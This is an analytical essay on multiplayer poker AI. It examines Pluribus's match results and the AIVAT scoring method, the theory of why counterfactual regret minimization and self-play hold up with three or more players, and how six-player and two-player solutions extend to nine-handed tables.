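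In the other format, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. The copies did not know who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately collude against the human. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and together lost 32 mbb/game. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of this form of poker, played another 5,000 hands after the paper was finished. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019) reports that he lost only 5 mbb/game.

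The table gives each result in favour of Pluribus, in mbb/game. The last column gives the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true win rate.

| Opposition | Hands | Result | Standard error | One-tailed p-value | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one copy | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 | −1 to 97 |
| Elias and Ferguson, each against five copies | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 | 3 to 62 |
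| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 | −3 to 83 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 | −14 to 65 |
| Loeliger alone | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 | −15 to 25 |

Brown and Sandholm report a statistically significant win in the game with five professionals, although the interval for that game just reaches zero. They used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning and so needs less evidence than a two-tailed test. This is reasonable when the question is whether a program makes a profit, but the result still passes only narrowly.

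The match against five copies of Pluribus gives slightly stronger evidence, and adding Loeliger's results doesn't change this much. Together, the three professionals lost 23 mbb/game, with a standard error of about 10.5, so the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 44. Pluribus would also have been unlikely to do this well in both formats if it had been only as good as its opponents.

The formats test different things. With five copies of the program at the table, the professional is the only player who departs from the self-play profile. If any of the three professionals had found a way to win steadily, that would have shown that the profile had a large deviation gain. None of them did, but a computer searching for the best reply might do better than a person.

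When Pluribus faced five professionals, every opponent played differently from the copies it had trained with. Even an exact equilibrium would guarantee nothing against such opponents, so this win supports Brown and Sandholm's view more directly. But winning 48 mbb/game shows only that Pluribus did better than the average player at the table. The five professionals lost about 10 mbb/game each on average, and one of them could have won more than Pluribus. The participant who played the most hands won 142 mbb/game, with a standard error of 86, but Brown and Sandholm warn that such results are too noisy to judge any individual.

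### How AIVAT reduces luck

Luck can hide a large difference in skill over 10,000 hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a heads-up match in which Claudico, an earlier program, lost to four professionals by more than 90 mbb/game over 80,000 hands, and even that result was not statistically conclusive. Brown and Sandholm therefore scored their matches with AIVAT, which removes some of the luck without favouring either side.

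Suppose Pluribus reaches a decision where its strategy is to raise half the time and call half the time. Rough estimates put raising at 3 big blinds and calling at 1, an average of 2. Once the hand is over, AIVAT corrects the result for the action that Pluribus happened to pick:

corrected result = actual result − estimate for the chosen action + average estimate over all actions.

If Pluribus raised, the correction is −3 + 2 = −1. If it called, the correction is −1 + 2 = +1. Each happens half the time, so the corrections average zero. If the estimate for raising should have been 7, the corrections would have been −3 and +3, which also average zero. Poor estimates therefore leave more noise in the score but do not bias it.

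AIVAT corrects for the deal in the same way, because the probability of each card is known. It can't correct for human decisions, since nobody knows how likely a person was to choose each action.

AIVAT also uses Pluribus's strategy for every hand it might hold. In the earlier river example, the pot is 16 chips, the bet is 8 and the bettor bluffs with a third of losing hands. Three quarters of the bets then come from winning hands. When the caller calls, a winning hand earns 24 and a bluff loses 8, so the average over the bettor's range is 16. AIVAT can score every called bet as 16, whichever hand the bettor held.

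When a professional played against five copies of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with another copy in the professional's seat. They compared the two results, so bad cards lowered the professional's score less.

In practice, AIVAT cuts the variance of the results about ninefold, so 10,000 adjusted hands are roughly as informative as 90,000 ordinary ones. 新智元's *1小时赢1000美元的AI赌神是怎样炼成的?* (2019) reports that Brown gave a larger figure, 12.5-fold, in an online question session. Without AIVAT, he said, the professionals would have had to play eight hours a day, five days a week, for four months.

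### How many hands would settle it

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. A standard error of 25 mbb/game over 10,000 hands means that a single adjusted hand has a standard deviation of 25 × √10,000 = 2,500 mbb, or 2.5 big blinds. To bring the standard error down to 5, the players would need

(2,500 / 5)² = 250,000 hands.

At the original match's pace and pay, that would take 300 days of play and cost $1.25 million. The interval would then extend only about 10 mbb/game on either side of the result, which is enough to distinguish a small win from a large one.

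The scores are still noisy enough for 13 hands to change them noticeably. The professionals played that many more than planned, and Brown and Sandholm left the extra hands out. Including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game, so Pluribus must have won about 33 big blinds in those 13 hands, even after adjustment. The extra hands may also explain why Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021 while the paper gives 0.028, because a win rate of 50.9 with a standard error of 25 produces the lower figure.

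A sample of this size can also produce misleading patterns. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, analysed the published hands and concluded that Pluribus became more risk-averse after winning or losing a pot. But Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and every hand starts with fresh stacks, so the result of one hand shouldn't affect how it plays the next. The pattern more likely comes from chance or the statistical model.

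### The loss before adjustment

Pluribus had a net loss of chips against five professionals before its score was adjusted with AIVAT. Paterson and Sanders (2025) plot the published hands in *Playing the Player* and cite this loss in calling the claimed win "contentious". According to a note reposted on the website *Pluribus Poker*, a programmer who loaded the hands into poker-tracking software in 2019 found the same loss, suspected a mistake, and then confirmed that the graph was right.

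The raw score is easy to check from the published records. *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played*, a small program for reading them, includes a sample hand with everyone's cards, the bets and six payoffs: −50, −200, −650, 0, 900 and 0. Pluribus folded a five and a three in that hand and lost nothing. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) describes checking the Pluribus hands by comparing the players' final stacks with the recorded payoffs.

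Brown and Sandholm's own figures also point to a loss for Pluribus. They list how many hands each of the 13 professionals played and each player's win rate after a modest correction for the quality of everyone's private cards. Multiplying the two for each player and adding the results gives the professionals a total profit of 725 big blinds. The corrections cancel out across the table, so Pluribus's corrected loss was about 73 mbb/game.

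AIVAT therefore changed Pluribus's result from a loss of about 73 mbb/game to a win of 48. The difference amounts to about a dozen full stacks over the match, but it is within the range of ordinary bad luck. The results of the professional who played most imply a standard error of about 82 mbb/game over 10,000 hands. If Pluribus's results were equally variable and its true win rate was 48, it would do as badly as −73 about 7% of the time.

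AIVAT starts from the chips that Pluribus won or lost, and its corrections average zero even if the program's estimates are bad. Paterson and Sanders object that it compares each decision with a perfect baseline from a stronger version of the same program, and so credits Pluribus for matching its own program's decisions. That would be a serious flaw, but Brown and Sandholm don't describe the method that way.

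Paterson and Sanders are right that a bluff can lose money and still get a positive score. In the river example, a called bluff loses 8 chips but scores 16. But a called bet with a winning hand also scores 16, although it earns 24. If the bettor bluffed with every losing hand, a called bet would score only 8, so AIVAT still penalises a bad strategy.

They also consider 10,000 hands too few and suggest at least 50,000. That is sensible for raw results, but scores adjusted with AIVAT need far fewer hands.

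A better reason for caution is that outsiders can't easily repeat the adjustment. AIVAT requires the probabilities of Pluribus's actions with every hand it might have held, and only the program can supply them. Brown and Sandholm did not release the code, because people play poker for money and they judged that the risk outweighed the benefit. They instead published detailed pseudocode that other researchers could use to build a similar program, but without the original, nobody else can recalculate the score or search for strategies that beat Pluribus.

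### The conditions of the test

Every player started each hand with 100 big blinds, regardless of earlier results. Brown and Sandholm did this to treat each hand as a separate sample, and they point out that 100 big blinds is the standard buy-in. In an ordinary cash game, though, some players soon have much more than others, and good play depends on how much each player can still bet. The matches did not test Pluribus on hands that began with unequal stacks.

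The professionals may also not have taken the game seriously enough. Paterson and Sanders argue that people who risk none of their own money may make wild plays they would otherwise avoid. Brown and Sandholm tried to prevent this by dividing $50,000 among the 13 players according to their adjusted results. Pay averaged $1 a hand and, within limits, rose or fell by $5 for every big blind won or lost. Players did not learn their adjusted scores until the end, so they didn't know whether they were behind and needed to gamble. These precautions were reasonable, although $5 is a small amount for players who have won millions.

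Opponents might also learn to beat the program if they had more time. Brown and Sandholm mention that top players lost to programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II but later worked out how to beat them. They suggest this happened because those programs, unlike the best heads-up poker programs, used methods with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee with six players either. Facebook AI responds that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt". They did have a fixed target, since Pluribus never changed its strategy. But poker involves so much luck that a player who found a weakness worth 50 mbb/game could not have confirmed it from a few thousand results.

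Ferguson said after the match that it was hard to work out what Pluribus was holding, and Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people find difficult. Its play matched some conventional advice, since it gave up calling as an opening move, except from the small blind. But it often bet into a player who had led the betting in the previous round, which many professionals consider a mistake. Brown and Sandholm see these choices as an outside view of optimal play. Since the strategy has no proven link to an equilibrium, it is better evidence that these choices work than that they are optimal.

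### Later programs

Paterson and Sanders take the case for practical results further with their own multiplayer program, Patrick. Pluribus ignores its opponents' habits, whereas Patrick looks for their mistakes and tries to exploit them. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands against 7,159 people, with blinds of one and two cents. It won 138 mbb/game before the site's fees and 30 after them, while the average player lost 130.

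Patrick's win before fees is too large to be luck, but its profit after fees is less certain. Paterson and Sanders give a margin of error of about 20 mbb/game, but it would be about 63 if Patrick's results varied as much from hand to hand as those of the professionals who played Pluribus. Patrick also played for the lowest stakes available, where opponents make many mistakes. Its results suggest that a program can make money at a multiplayer table without approximating an equilibrium, but not that it could beat strong players.

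*SpinGPT* applies a language model to three-player tournaments. The model first learned to imitate 320,000 decisions by Narada Maugin, one of its designers, who had played these tournaments professionally. It then trained on 270,000 hands from a commercial solver, which covered only situations with two players left after the flop. It learned to play three-player pots only from Maugin's decisions.

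The imitation-only version beat Slumbot, a strong heads-up program, by 134 ± 129 mbb/game over 30,000 hands. At first it lost heavily because it kept going all-in, which is often right with the 25 big blinds that players start with in these tournaments but very poor play with the 200 used against Slumbot. The designers had to add a rule that replaced all-in bets with smaller ones. Programs can therefore play well with the stack sizes they trained on and badly with others, so the equal stacks in the Pluribus matches are a real limitation.

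The finished version of SpinGPT beat the imitation-only version by 132 ± 72 mbb/game, but it has not yet played strong people in a tournament. Its designers knew of no other strong program for the three-player format that they could test it against. Judging programs by whom they beat is difficult in practice because it requires strong opponents who are available for thousands of hands. GTO Wizard AI can play multiplayer poker, but even its 2026 benchmark consists of heads-up matches.

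Neither Pluribus experiment included a nine-handed table. Brown did not see larger tables as the next goal. "We're going to close the books on poker now," he told Scientific American in 2019, "because this was the final milestone."

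## Whether self-play can be trusted with three or more players

Pluribus learned its blueprint by playing against copies of itself, as most strong poker programs have done. In a two-player zero-sum game, theory supports this method because CFR's average strategies approach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy protects its user against any opponent. With three or more players, self-play could end far from any equilibrium, or it could produce a strategy that does well against the copies it trained with but badly against other opponents.

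Reaching an equilibrium is neither enough to protect a player from losing nor clearly necessary for winning. In Offense-Defense, player 0 can lose even when everyone starts from an exact equilibrium, while programs with no proven link to an equilibrium have won competitions. Two separate measures are therefore needed: deviation gain for how far the strategies are from an equilibrium, and vulnerability for how much a player can lose when the others change their strategies.

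### What CFR still guarantees

Part of CFR's guarantee holds for any number of players. After T iterations, each player's average regret is at most a constant divided by the square root of T, because the proof treats each player separately and holds whatever the opponents do. Over a long run, then, no player could have done much better by using one fixed strategy. If a mediator picked one iteration at random and told each player to use their strategy from it, the players would be close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

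In actual play, each player has to use a marginal strategy instead, which for CFR is the average of that player's own strategies. MacQueen and Wright describe a small game in which two players each choose a or b, and the marginal strategies no longer form an equilibrium.

| Choices | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose a | 1 | 0 |
| Both choose b | 0 | 1 |
| They choose differently | −1 | −1 |

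Suppose self-play alternates between both players choosing a and both choosing b. Each player then averages 1/2. Player 1 would have averaged 0 by always choosing a and −1/2 by always choosing b, so player 1 has no regret, and neither does player 2. But each player's marginal strategy is to choose a or b at random with equal probability. If both players do this independently, they choose differently in half of all games and each lose 1/4 on average. Player 1 could then raise its average to 0 by always choosing a. Adding a dummy third player who pays the other two players' combined winnings and collects their combined losses makes this a three-player zero-sum game with the same problem.

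Gibson proved that CFR at least learns to avoid certain errors. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the opponents do. In two-player Kuhn poker, calling with the jack and folding the king are both strictly dominated. Once players stop making those mistakes, betting with the queen becomes a mistake too, because only the king will call. CFR stops using actions of both kinds if two conditions hold:

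- The opponents must keep reaching the situation often enough for the player to go on learning about it.
- The algorithm must rarely find itself with no action whose regret total is positive, since it then has to choose arbitrarily.

Gibson could not prove that the second condition always holds. But in two simplified versions of three-player limit hold'em, the algorithm eventually met fewer than one such case per iteration.

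Avoiding these errors can be enough to play well in a very small game. Gibson ran a tournament of two-player Kuhn poker that included three equilibrium strategies and one that avoided dominated actions but otherwise chose at random. This last strategy broke even against the equilibrium strategies and earned the most overall, 43 thousandths of a chip per game compared with their 33 to 36. Dominated actions are rarer in hold'em, and Gibson leaves open how far the theorem explains CFR's success there.

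The theorem also has a gap, since Gibson shows that a player can have no regret and still end up with an average strategy that is strictly dominated as a whole. For example, suppose player 1 earns 3 by playing A against a or B against b, loses 3 by playing A against b or B against a, and always earns 1 by playing C. Player 2 always earns 0. If play alternates between A against a and B against b, player 1 averages 3 and has no regret. But player 1's average strategy plays A and B equally often, which earns 0 on average against anything player 2 does, so C would always be better.

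With two players, CFR's guarantee weakens only gradually as a game moves away from zero-sum. Gibson's theorem, which covers only two-player games, shows that if the payoffs always add up to within δ of zero and both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies have a deviation gain of at most 2(ε + δ). A card room's fee moves heads-up poker away from zero-sum in this way, but CFR's guarantee is still useful if the fee is small enough. In Gibson's tests on a reduced two-player hold'em game with altered payoffs, the strategies came much closer to equilibrium than the theorem guarantees.

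### How close self-play has come to equilibrium

Without a guarantee, researchers can still run CFR on a small game and measure the result. Abou Risk and Szafron did this for three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (2010). Their Leduc deck has eight cards, two each of four ranks. Each player antes one chip and gets one private card. One shared card is dealt between the two betting rounds. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second.

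After 100 million iterations, they held two players' strategies fixed and searched for the third player's best reply, then repeated this for each seat. In Kuhn poker, this gave the 0.0045 antes a hand that Ganzfried recalls. In Leduc poker, every player could gain more than 0.11 antes a hand. Player 2 was losing 0.196 antes a hand and could have cut the loss to 0.066 by changing only its own strategy.

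For 13 years, this result suggested that CFR does not get near an equilibrium in three-player Leduc poker. MacQueen and Wright then repeated the experiment from many random starting points and found much smaller gains.

| Game | Method | Largest deviation gain, in antes per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, four cards | CFR, 2010 | 0.0045 |
| Leduc | CFR, 2010 | 0.130 |
| Leduc | CFR, 2023, 30 runs | 0.017 |
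| Leduc | CFR+, 2023, 900 runs | 0.013 |

It isn't clear why the two Leduc experiments differ so much. The newer CFR runs took only 10,000 iterations, but early programs often sampled just one random deal per iteration, so the counts may not represent the same amount of work. The newer results are more convincing because they come from many runs that all ended close to equilibrium. But they cover only one small game, and they don't show that the remaining gain would shrink to zero with more iterations.

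More iterations can even make the strategies worse, as they did when Ganzfried ran CFR on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards. In a game this small, a researcher can easily deal with this by measuring the deviation gain at regular intervals and keeping the profile with the lowest gain.

Nobody can measure how far strategies are from equilibrium in full-sized hold'em with three or more players. Abou Risk and Szafron judged the measurement infeasible even for a simplified version of three-player limit hold'em, because they would have needed a separate CFR run to find each player's best reply, and a single run took months. A team training a hold'em program by self-play may therefore be unable to tell whether recent training moved the strategies closer to equilibrium or further away.

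### Projected exploitability descent

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* proposes a method that calculates how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, adds up these gains, and adjusts all the strategies to reduce the total. The total is zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium. CFR instead reduces each player's regret, without directly reducing the distance from equilibrium.

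Each iteration has three steps:

1. Find every player's best reply to the current strategies, which takes one linear program per player.
2. Treat those replies as fixed, calculate how the total gain would respond to a small change in each probability, and move every strategy a short way in the direction that lowers the total fastest.
3. If the result is not a valid strategy, for example because some probabilities no longer add up correctly, replace it with the nearest valid one.

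The game with choices a and b shows how this works. Write p and q for the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose a. When both are 1/2, player 1's best reply is a and player 2's is b, and the total gain is

(1 − p)(3q − 1) + q(2 − 3p) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

At that point the total falls by 2 for each unit increase in p and rises by 2 for each unit increase in q. A step of 0.05 times these slopes moves p to 0.6 and q to 0.4, which reduces the total to 0.16. A second step moves them to 0.67 and 0.33 and reduces the total to about 0.013. The exact equilibrium nearby is p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, where both players lose 1/3 on average, more than the 1/4 they lost at the start. A smaller deviation gain means only that the players have less to gain by changing strategy alone.

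On the five-card Kuhn game, the method reduced the deviation gain to 0.0016 after 20,000 iterations. Ganzfried also tried minimising only the largest of the three gains, the usual measure of distance from equilibrium, but that version stopped at 0.0236. The largest gain is harder to reduce in small steps because the player who has it can change abruptly. Adding up the gains removes those switches, though the total still changes abruptly when a player's best reply changes.

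Ganzfried compared the method with CFR and with fictitious play, an older form of self-play in which each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of the others' past strategies. Descent improved steadily throughout the five-card runs, whereas the other two did better early on but were less stable. Descent again improved almost without interruption in the six-card game, but CFR and fictitious play stayed ahead of it for the whole run, and fictitious play did best.

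Part of the reason may be that the method's steps shrink to less than a hundredth of their original size by the end, which makes it hard to make up for a slow start. The problem is also non-convex, so descent can get stuck before it reaches an equilibrium.

The best results came from combining the methods. Ganzfried ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, then started descent from the best profile it had produced. This brought the deviation gain well below 0.0001 chips a hand, less than a fortieth of what CFR had left in the four-card game in 2010. Starting with CFR also helped, but less. There is no proof that either combination will work in other games. In its present form, the method also has to store every sequence of actions in memory, which makes three-player Leduc poker too large for it.

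Self-play also seems to do better in poker than in many other games. Ganzfried cites tests by Dongge Wang and colleagues on games in which each player acts once, including games with random payoffs. In these tests, regret matching, the rule CFR applies at each information set, usually ended too far from any equilibrium to count as a method for finding one. Its good results in small poker games are therefore probably due partly to poker itself.

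### Refining the strategy during play

Programs such as Pluribus use subgame solving to refine their self-play strategies during a hand, but the safety proofs for this technique cover only two-player games. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) tested the technique with more players.

Refinement without any safety check raised the deviation gain by more than a small tolerance in 80% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc poker. The standard safe method for two-player games reduced these figures to 29% and 2%, but with three players it no longer ruled out harm.

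The two-player method fails because money can move between opponents. Li and Huang illustrate this with a game in which one player, the resolver, changes strategy. The second player can respond, and the third has no decisions to make.

| Situation | Resolver | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strategies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolver changes strategy | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Second player responds | −1 | 0 | +1 |

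The original profile is an equilibrium. After the resolver's change, the second player loses 1 and could recover it by responding, so the deviation gain rises from 0 to 1. The two-player check tests whether an opponent could now earn more than before. The second player could not, because its best response only brings it back to 0. The harm appears only in the third player's result, which has risen to +1.

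Li and Huang prove a limit on how much a refinement can raise the deviation gain. In poker without a fee, the limit is the sum of three amounts:

- how much the resolver could have gained by changing only the part of the original strategy that applies in the subgame
- how far the new strategy falls short of the best one there against the original opponents
- how much every opponent could now gain in the subgame compared with what the original strategies gave them

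Payoffs that do not sum to a constant would add a fourth amount. A program can calculate the limit after each refinement and keep its original strategy if the limit is too high.

This rule blocked every harmful refinement in three-player Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker with up to six players. It still allowed 86% of the refinements that the standard method produced in Leduc poker and 41% in Kuhn poker. With six players, checking the rule took 27 seconds, while the refinement itself took 170 minutes. Li and Huang suggest that programs like Pluribus could use the same rule, but they did not test it on hold'em. The rule also compares the new profile only with the old one, so if self-play has left the blueprint far from equilibrium, the rule does not bring it closer.

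### When a strategy holds up against strangers

MacQueen and Wright use a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to show how badly self-play can prepare a player for partners it didn't train with. Player 1 sees whether the hidden hand is A or B and sends one of two signals. Everyone gets 1 if Players 2 and 3 both guess the hand correctly, and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, and different CFR runs settled on different conventions. Players from the same run coordinated successfully, but a player who joined partners from a run with the other convention could lose the entire payoff.

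Something similar happened in the much larger game of Diplomacy. MacQueen and Wright mention DORA, a self-play program for a no-message version of this negotiation game. It played well against copies of itself but poorly against programs that played like people.

Poker players have less reason to develop conventions, since they don't share a payoff. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property that explains when self-play strategies are safe, and found one in games that can be split into two-player games. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every opponent, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If each of these smaller games is constant-sum, much of the two-player theory applies.

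Their theorem covers games that come close to this. It uses two numbers:

- δ is the largest difference, for any player and any combination of strategies, between the average payoff in the real game and the total from the two-player games.
- γ is the most that a player could gain by changing strategy in any one of the two-player games, when the players are at or near an equilibrium of the whole.

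For a game with n players, a marginal strategy that comes from a coarse correlated equilibrium then satisfies

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

To see why, suppose first that δ is zero. A player's payoff is then a sum of separate results, one against each opponent, so it doesn't matter whether the opponents' choices are correlated with each other. This is why the marginal strategies still form an equilibrium in such a game. (The game with choices a and b isn't of this kind even with a dummy player, because the dummy's payoff depends on whether the other two match.)

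Opponents gain nothing by coordinating against the player, since each of them can affect only one of the two-player games. The players are within γ of an equilibrium in each of those games, so the worst possible opponent can lower the player's payoff by at most γ, and n − 1 opponents can lower it by at most (n − 1)γ. If the real payoffs differ from the sum of the two-player payoffs by up to δ, the bound grows by 2δ, because the difference can affect both the training result and the result against new opponents.

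Offense-Defense is a sum of two-player constant-sum games, so δ is zero, but player 1 or 2 could gain β in the game against player 0 by attacking. With three players the bound is therefore 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

### Bad Card: a game that splits up only after learning

MacQueen and Wright use a simplified game called Bad Card to show that poker does not, in general, split into two-player games. A dealer, whose payoff is always 0, gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good cards. If the player with the bad card folds, everyone takes back their ante. If that player calls, the other two each decide whether to call or fold. The player with the bad card then wins β if both of them fold and loses β otherwise.

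| Other two players | Result of calling with the bad card |
|---|---|
| Both call | −β |
| Only the first calls | −β |
| Only the second calls | −β |
| Both fold | +β |

If this result were the sum of one amount that depends on the first opponent and another that depends on the second, the top and bottom rows would have the same total as the two middle rows. Instead, the top and bottom rows total 0 and the middle rows total −2β, so no set of two-player games can produce these payoffs. MacQueen and Wright calculate that the game is within β of a suitable sum, but with δ = β the theorem allows a loss of 2β, which is the whole range between winning and losing.

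An ordinary bluff into two opponents has the same structure. In the earlier river example, the bluff wins 16 chips if both opponents fold and loses 8 if either calls. The results for the four combinations of calls and folds cannot come from two separate contests, one against each opponent, because one opponent's fold is worth nothing to the bettor unless the other folds too.

Self-play can remove the difficulty in Bad Card. Folding a good card is a dominated action, so players learn to stop. Calling with the bad card then always loses β, so they learn to stop that too. Once they do, nobody wins or loses anything, so the remaining game is trivially a sum of two-player games.

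MacQueen and Wright therefore also prove a version of the theorem that covers only the strategies that self-play produces. This version requires the real game to be close to a sum of two-player games for those strategies, and it guarantees a player protection only against opponents who also learned by self-play.

### The Leduc experiment

The second version of the theorem is the one MacQueen and Wright could test on three-player Leduc poker. They trained 30 strategy profiles with CFR+ from different random starting points, then combined a player 1, a player 2 and a player 3 from these profiles in every possible way, which makes 27,000 match-ups. A program adjusted the payoffs of three two-player games until their totals matched the real results as closely as possible and no player could gain much in any one of them. They repeated the procedure 30 times with new profiles.

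δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004 antes per hand. The table shows what the formula gives with these values. The nine-player figure is only an illustration, because nobody measured δ or γ with nine players. This version of Leduc poker has only eight cards, so nine people could not play it.

| Players | (n − 1)γ | 2δ | Bound on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 9 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.050 |

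If both values stayed the same, adding six players would nearly double the bound. But the values might well change. More players means more situations like the bluff into two opponents, where the result depends on what several people do together, and that could increase δ.

MacQueen and Wright also played the strategies against each other to measure their actual vulnerability. The bound was 1.89 to 3.05 times the actual vulnerability, and 2.51 times on average. A self-taught strategy therefore lost only about a hundredth of an ante per hand against the worst combination of other self-taught strategies. In the Hanabi game, δ was 0.5 and the bound was about 1, the entire payoff, which matches what happened when players with different conventions played together.

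The opponents in the Leduc experiment all came from the same algorithm, and their starting points differed only slightly. MacQueen and Wright measured how much the profiles differed in the hands they produced, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The two least similar profiles in a run scored only 0.22 on average. The run with the most varied profiles also had the highest vulnerability, so a wider range of opponents might have revealed greater vulnerability.

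### Results against other kinds of opponents

Abou Risk and Szafron tested their programs against a more varied field in a three-player limit hold'em tournament with seven programs. Three of the seven ignored their cards: one always called, one always raised, and one chose between the two at random. A second tournament left these three out and added variants of the CFR programs. The table gives average winnings in mbb/game. PR2 is the program that distinguished only between above-average and below-average hands. IR16, another CFR program, used 16 groups in each round but did not retain the groups from earlier rounds. Poki, an older program that did not use CFR, had won the multiplayer event of the 2008 computer competition.

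| Program | With the three that ignored their cards | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 | +530 | −47 |
| IR16 | +341 | +57 |
| Poki | +327 | −72 |

PR2 came first against one set of opponents and second to last against the other. It used the same self-play strategy both times, so its ranking depended on who else was playing.

IR16 was the more reliable program overall, but at one table, against the program that always raised and the one that called or raised at random, it lost 636 mbb/game. A player who folded every hand would have lost 500. In heads-up poker, an equilibrium player profits from opponents who bet without looking at their cards, but here two such opponents at once beat a program that had trained only against copies of itself. Coarse grouping of hands may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since PR2 used even coarser groups and won 734 mbb/game at the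 same table.

CFR programs have done consistently well in competition. IR16 won the three-player events of 2009 with 319 mbb/game, and it made a profit against every pair of opponents from other teams. Gibson's program won the 2012 events, earning 28 mbb/game in the one ranked by total winnings. Its margin was smaller probably because its opponents were stronger. These results show that self-play can produce a strategy that beats other programs, but the winners' strategies may have been far from equilibrium.

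*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* describes a cleaner test of equilibrium play, using three-player Kuhn poker. Szafron and colleagues had already found exact equilibria for this game by algebra, so the agent did not depend on self-play having converged. Its opponents were ten programs students had written for a class project. Some used neural networks or CFR, some tried to model their opponents, and some followed fixed rules. Each group of three played 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards every time, and repeated this ten times.

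The equilibrium agent finished first with 281,000 chips, and the runner-up had 254,000. The designers tried two versions, from opposite ends of the range of safer equilibria, and they scored about the same. Much of the money came from one very weak program, which lost more than 950,000 chips.

The lead is uncertain. Winnings and losses should cancel out, but the 11 published scores add up to about −177,000 chips, more than the gap between first and second place. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy or give a margin of error. The test's designers also point out that a result from one small game may not apply to others. The test does show that an equilibrium strategy can do well against a mixed group of opponents who are not playing an equilibrium, even though no theorem guarantees this.

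### The step to Texas hold'em

MacQueen and Wright suggest that their theorem may explain why self-play works in multiplayer Texas hold'em. Good players, whether human or trained by self-play, may keep to a part of the game that is close to a sum of two-player games, with small values of δ and γ. This remains a conjecture because hold'em is far too large for them to measure either number, and they offer Leduc poker only as a suggestive example.

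The idea is plausible partly because most players at a full table fold early, so much of the later play is between two people, where the theory works best. But the earlier decisions involved everyone at the table, and in some pots three or more players stay in.

Pluribus's success fits the conjecture but isn't independent evidence for it, because the conjecture was proposed to explain that success. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only when the opponents are good. IR16 suffered its worst loss against two programs that never looked at their cards.

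## How far two-player and six-player solutions carry over to nine seats

A nine-player hand usually becomes a smaller one as players fold. If the first three players fold, six remain, and if all but two fold, the rest of the hand is heads-up. Good solutions for six and two players therefore cover a lot of nine-player poker, but only approximately. They leave out opening play from the three extra seats and many pots with three or more players.

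### What the folded players leave behind

When the first three players at a nine-handed cash table fold, the other six have the same blinds, order of play and choices as players at a six-handed table. (If everyone pays an ante, the pot also holds three extra antes.) But the cards still in play differ slightly. People mostly fold weak hands, so removing those six cards leaves more high ones than usual, an effect poker players call card removal.

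A simple model gives an idea of how much folds affect the remaining players' hands. Suppose three players have folded, and that players fold every hand without an ace and never fold a hand with one. The six folded cards then contain no aces, so the next player's hand comes from 46 cards that include all four. It contains at least one ace in 174 of 1,035 cases, or 16.8%, compared with 198 of 1,326, or 14.9%, if the folds carried no information.

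| Players who folded | They fold all their aces | They fold half their hands with an ace | They never fold an ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9% | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 14.9% | 17.0% | 20.2% |

The middle column is probably closest to real play, because players in early seats fold many weak aces. After three folds, the chance rises by less than a percentage point, so a six-handed solution should be a good guide for most hands. The effect is larger after seven folds, when a small blind who bluffs is more likely than usual to face an ace.

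Two-player solutions carry over to nine seats less well than six-player solutions do. In heads-up poker, the dealer posts the small blind, acts first before the flop and acts last in later rounds. At a nine-handed table, if everyone folds to the small blind, that player acts first in every round. If the dealer raises and only the big blind calls, the order after the flop matches heads-up poker, but the small blind's forced bet stays in the pot. Even a perfect solution of heads-up hold'em would therefore not apply directly to these hands. Without rake, they are still two-player constant-sum games, which CFR can solve once someone supplies the players' starting ranges.

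### Starting ranges from an unsolved game

At the start of a heads-up hand, each player can have any two cards. Two players who reach the flop at a nine-handed table have already made choices with seven other people in the hand, so their ranges depend on a nine-player game that nobody has solved.

The river example used earlier shows what a wrong range can do. With a pot of 16 chips and a bet of 8, bluffing with a third of losing hands is right only if the bettor has the winning hand half the time. Suppose the bettor's range in fact contains the winning hand only 40% of the time. In 100 deals, the same bluffing rate gives 40 bets with winning hands and 20 bluffs. A caller who always calls then earns

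20 × 24 − 40 × 8 = 160 chips

more than one who always folds. That is 1.6 chips a deal, or a tenth of the pot, although the solution was exact for the range it assumed. The bettor should have bluffed with only 22% of losing hands. Spending more computing time on the river would not have corrected this.

The error also spreads through the hand. The ranges on the turn depend on the ranges at the start of the flop and on how each hand played the flop, and the river ranges depend on the turn in the same way, so a mistake before the flop affects every later two-player solution. Whether a hand is worth playing before the flop also depends on how much it will earn afterwards, which depends on both players' ranges. Finding an equilibrium of the whole game therefore means solving for play before and after the flop together.

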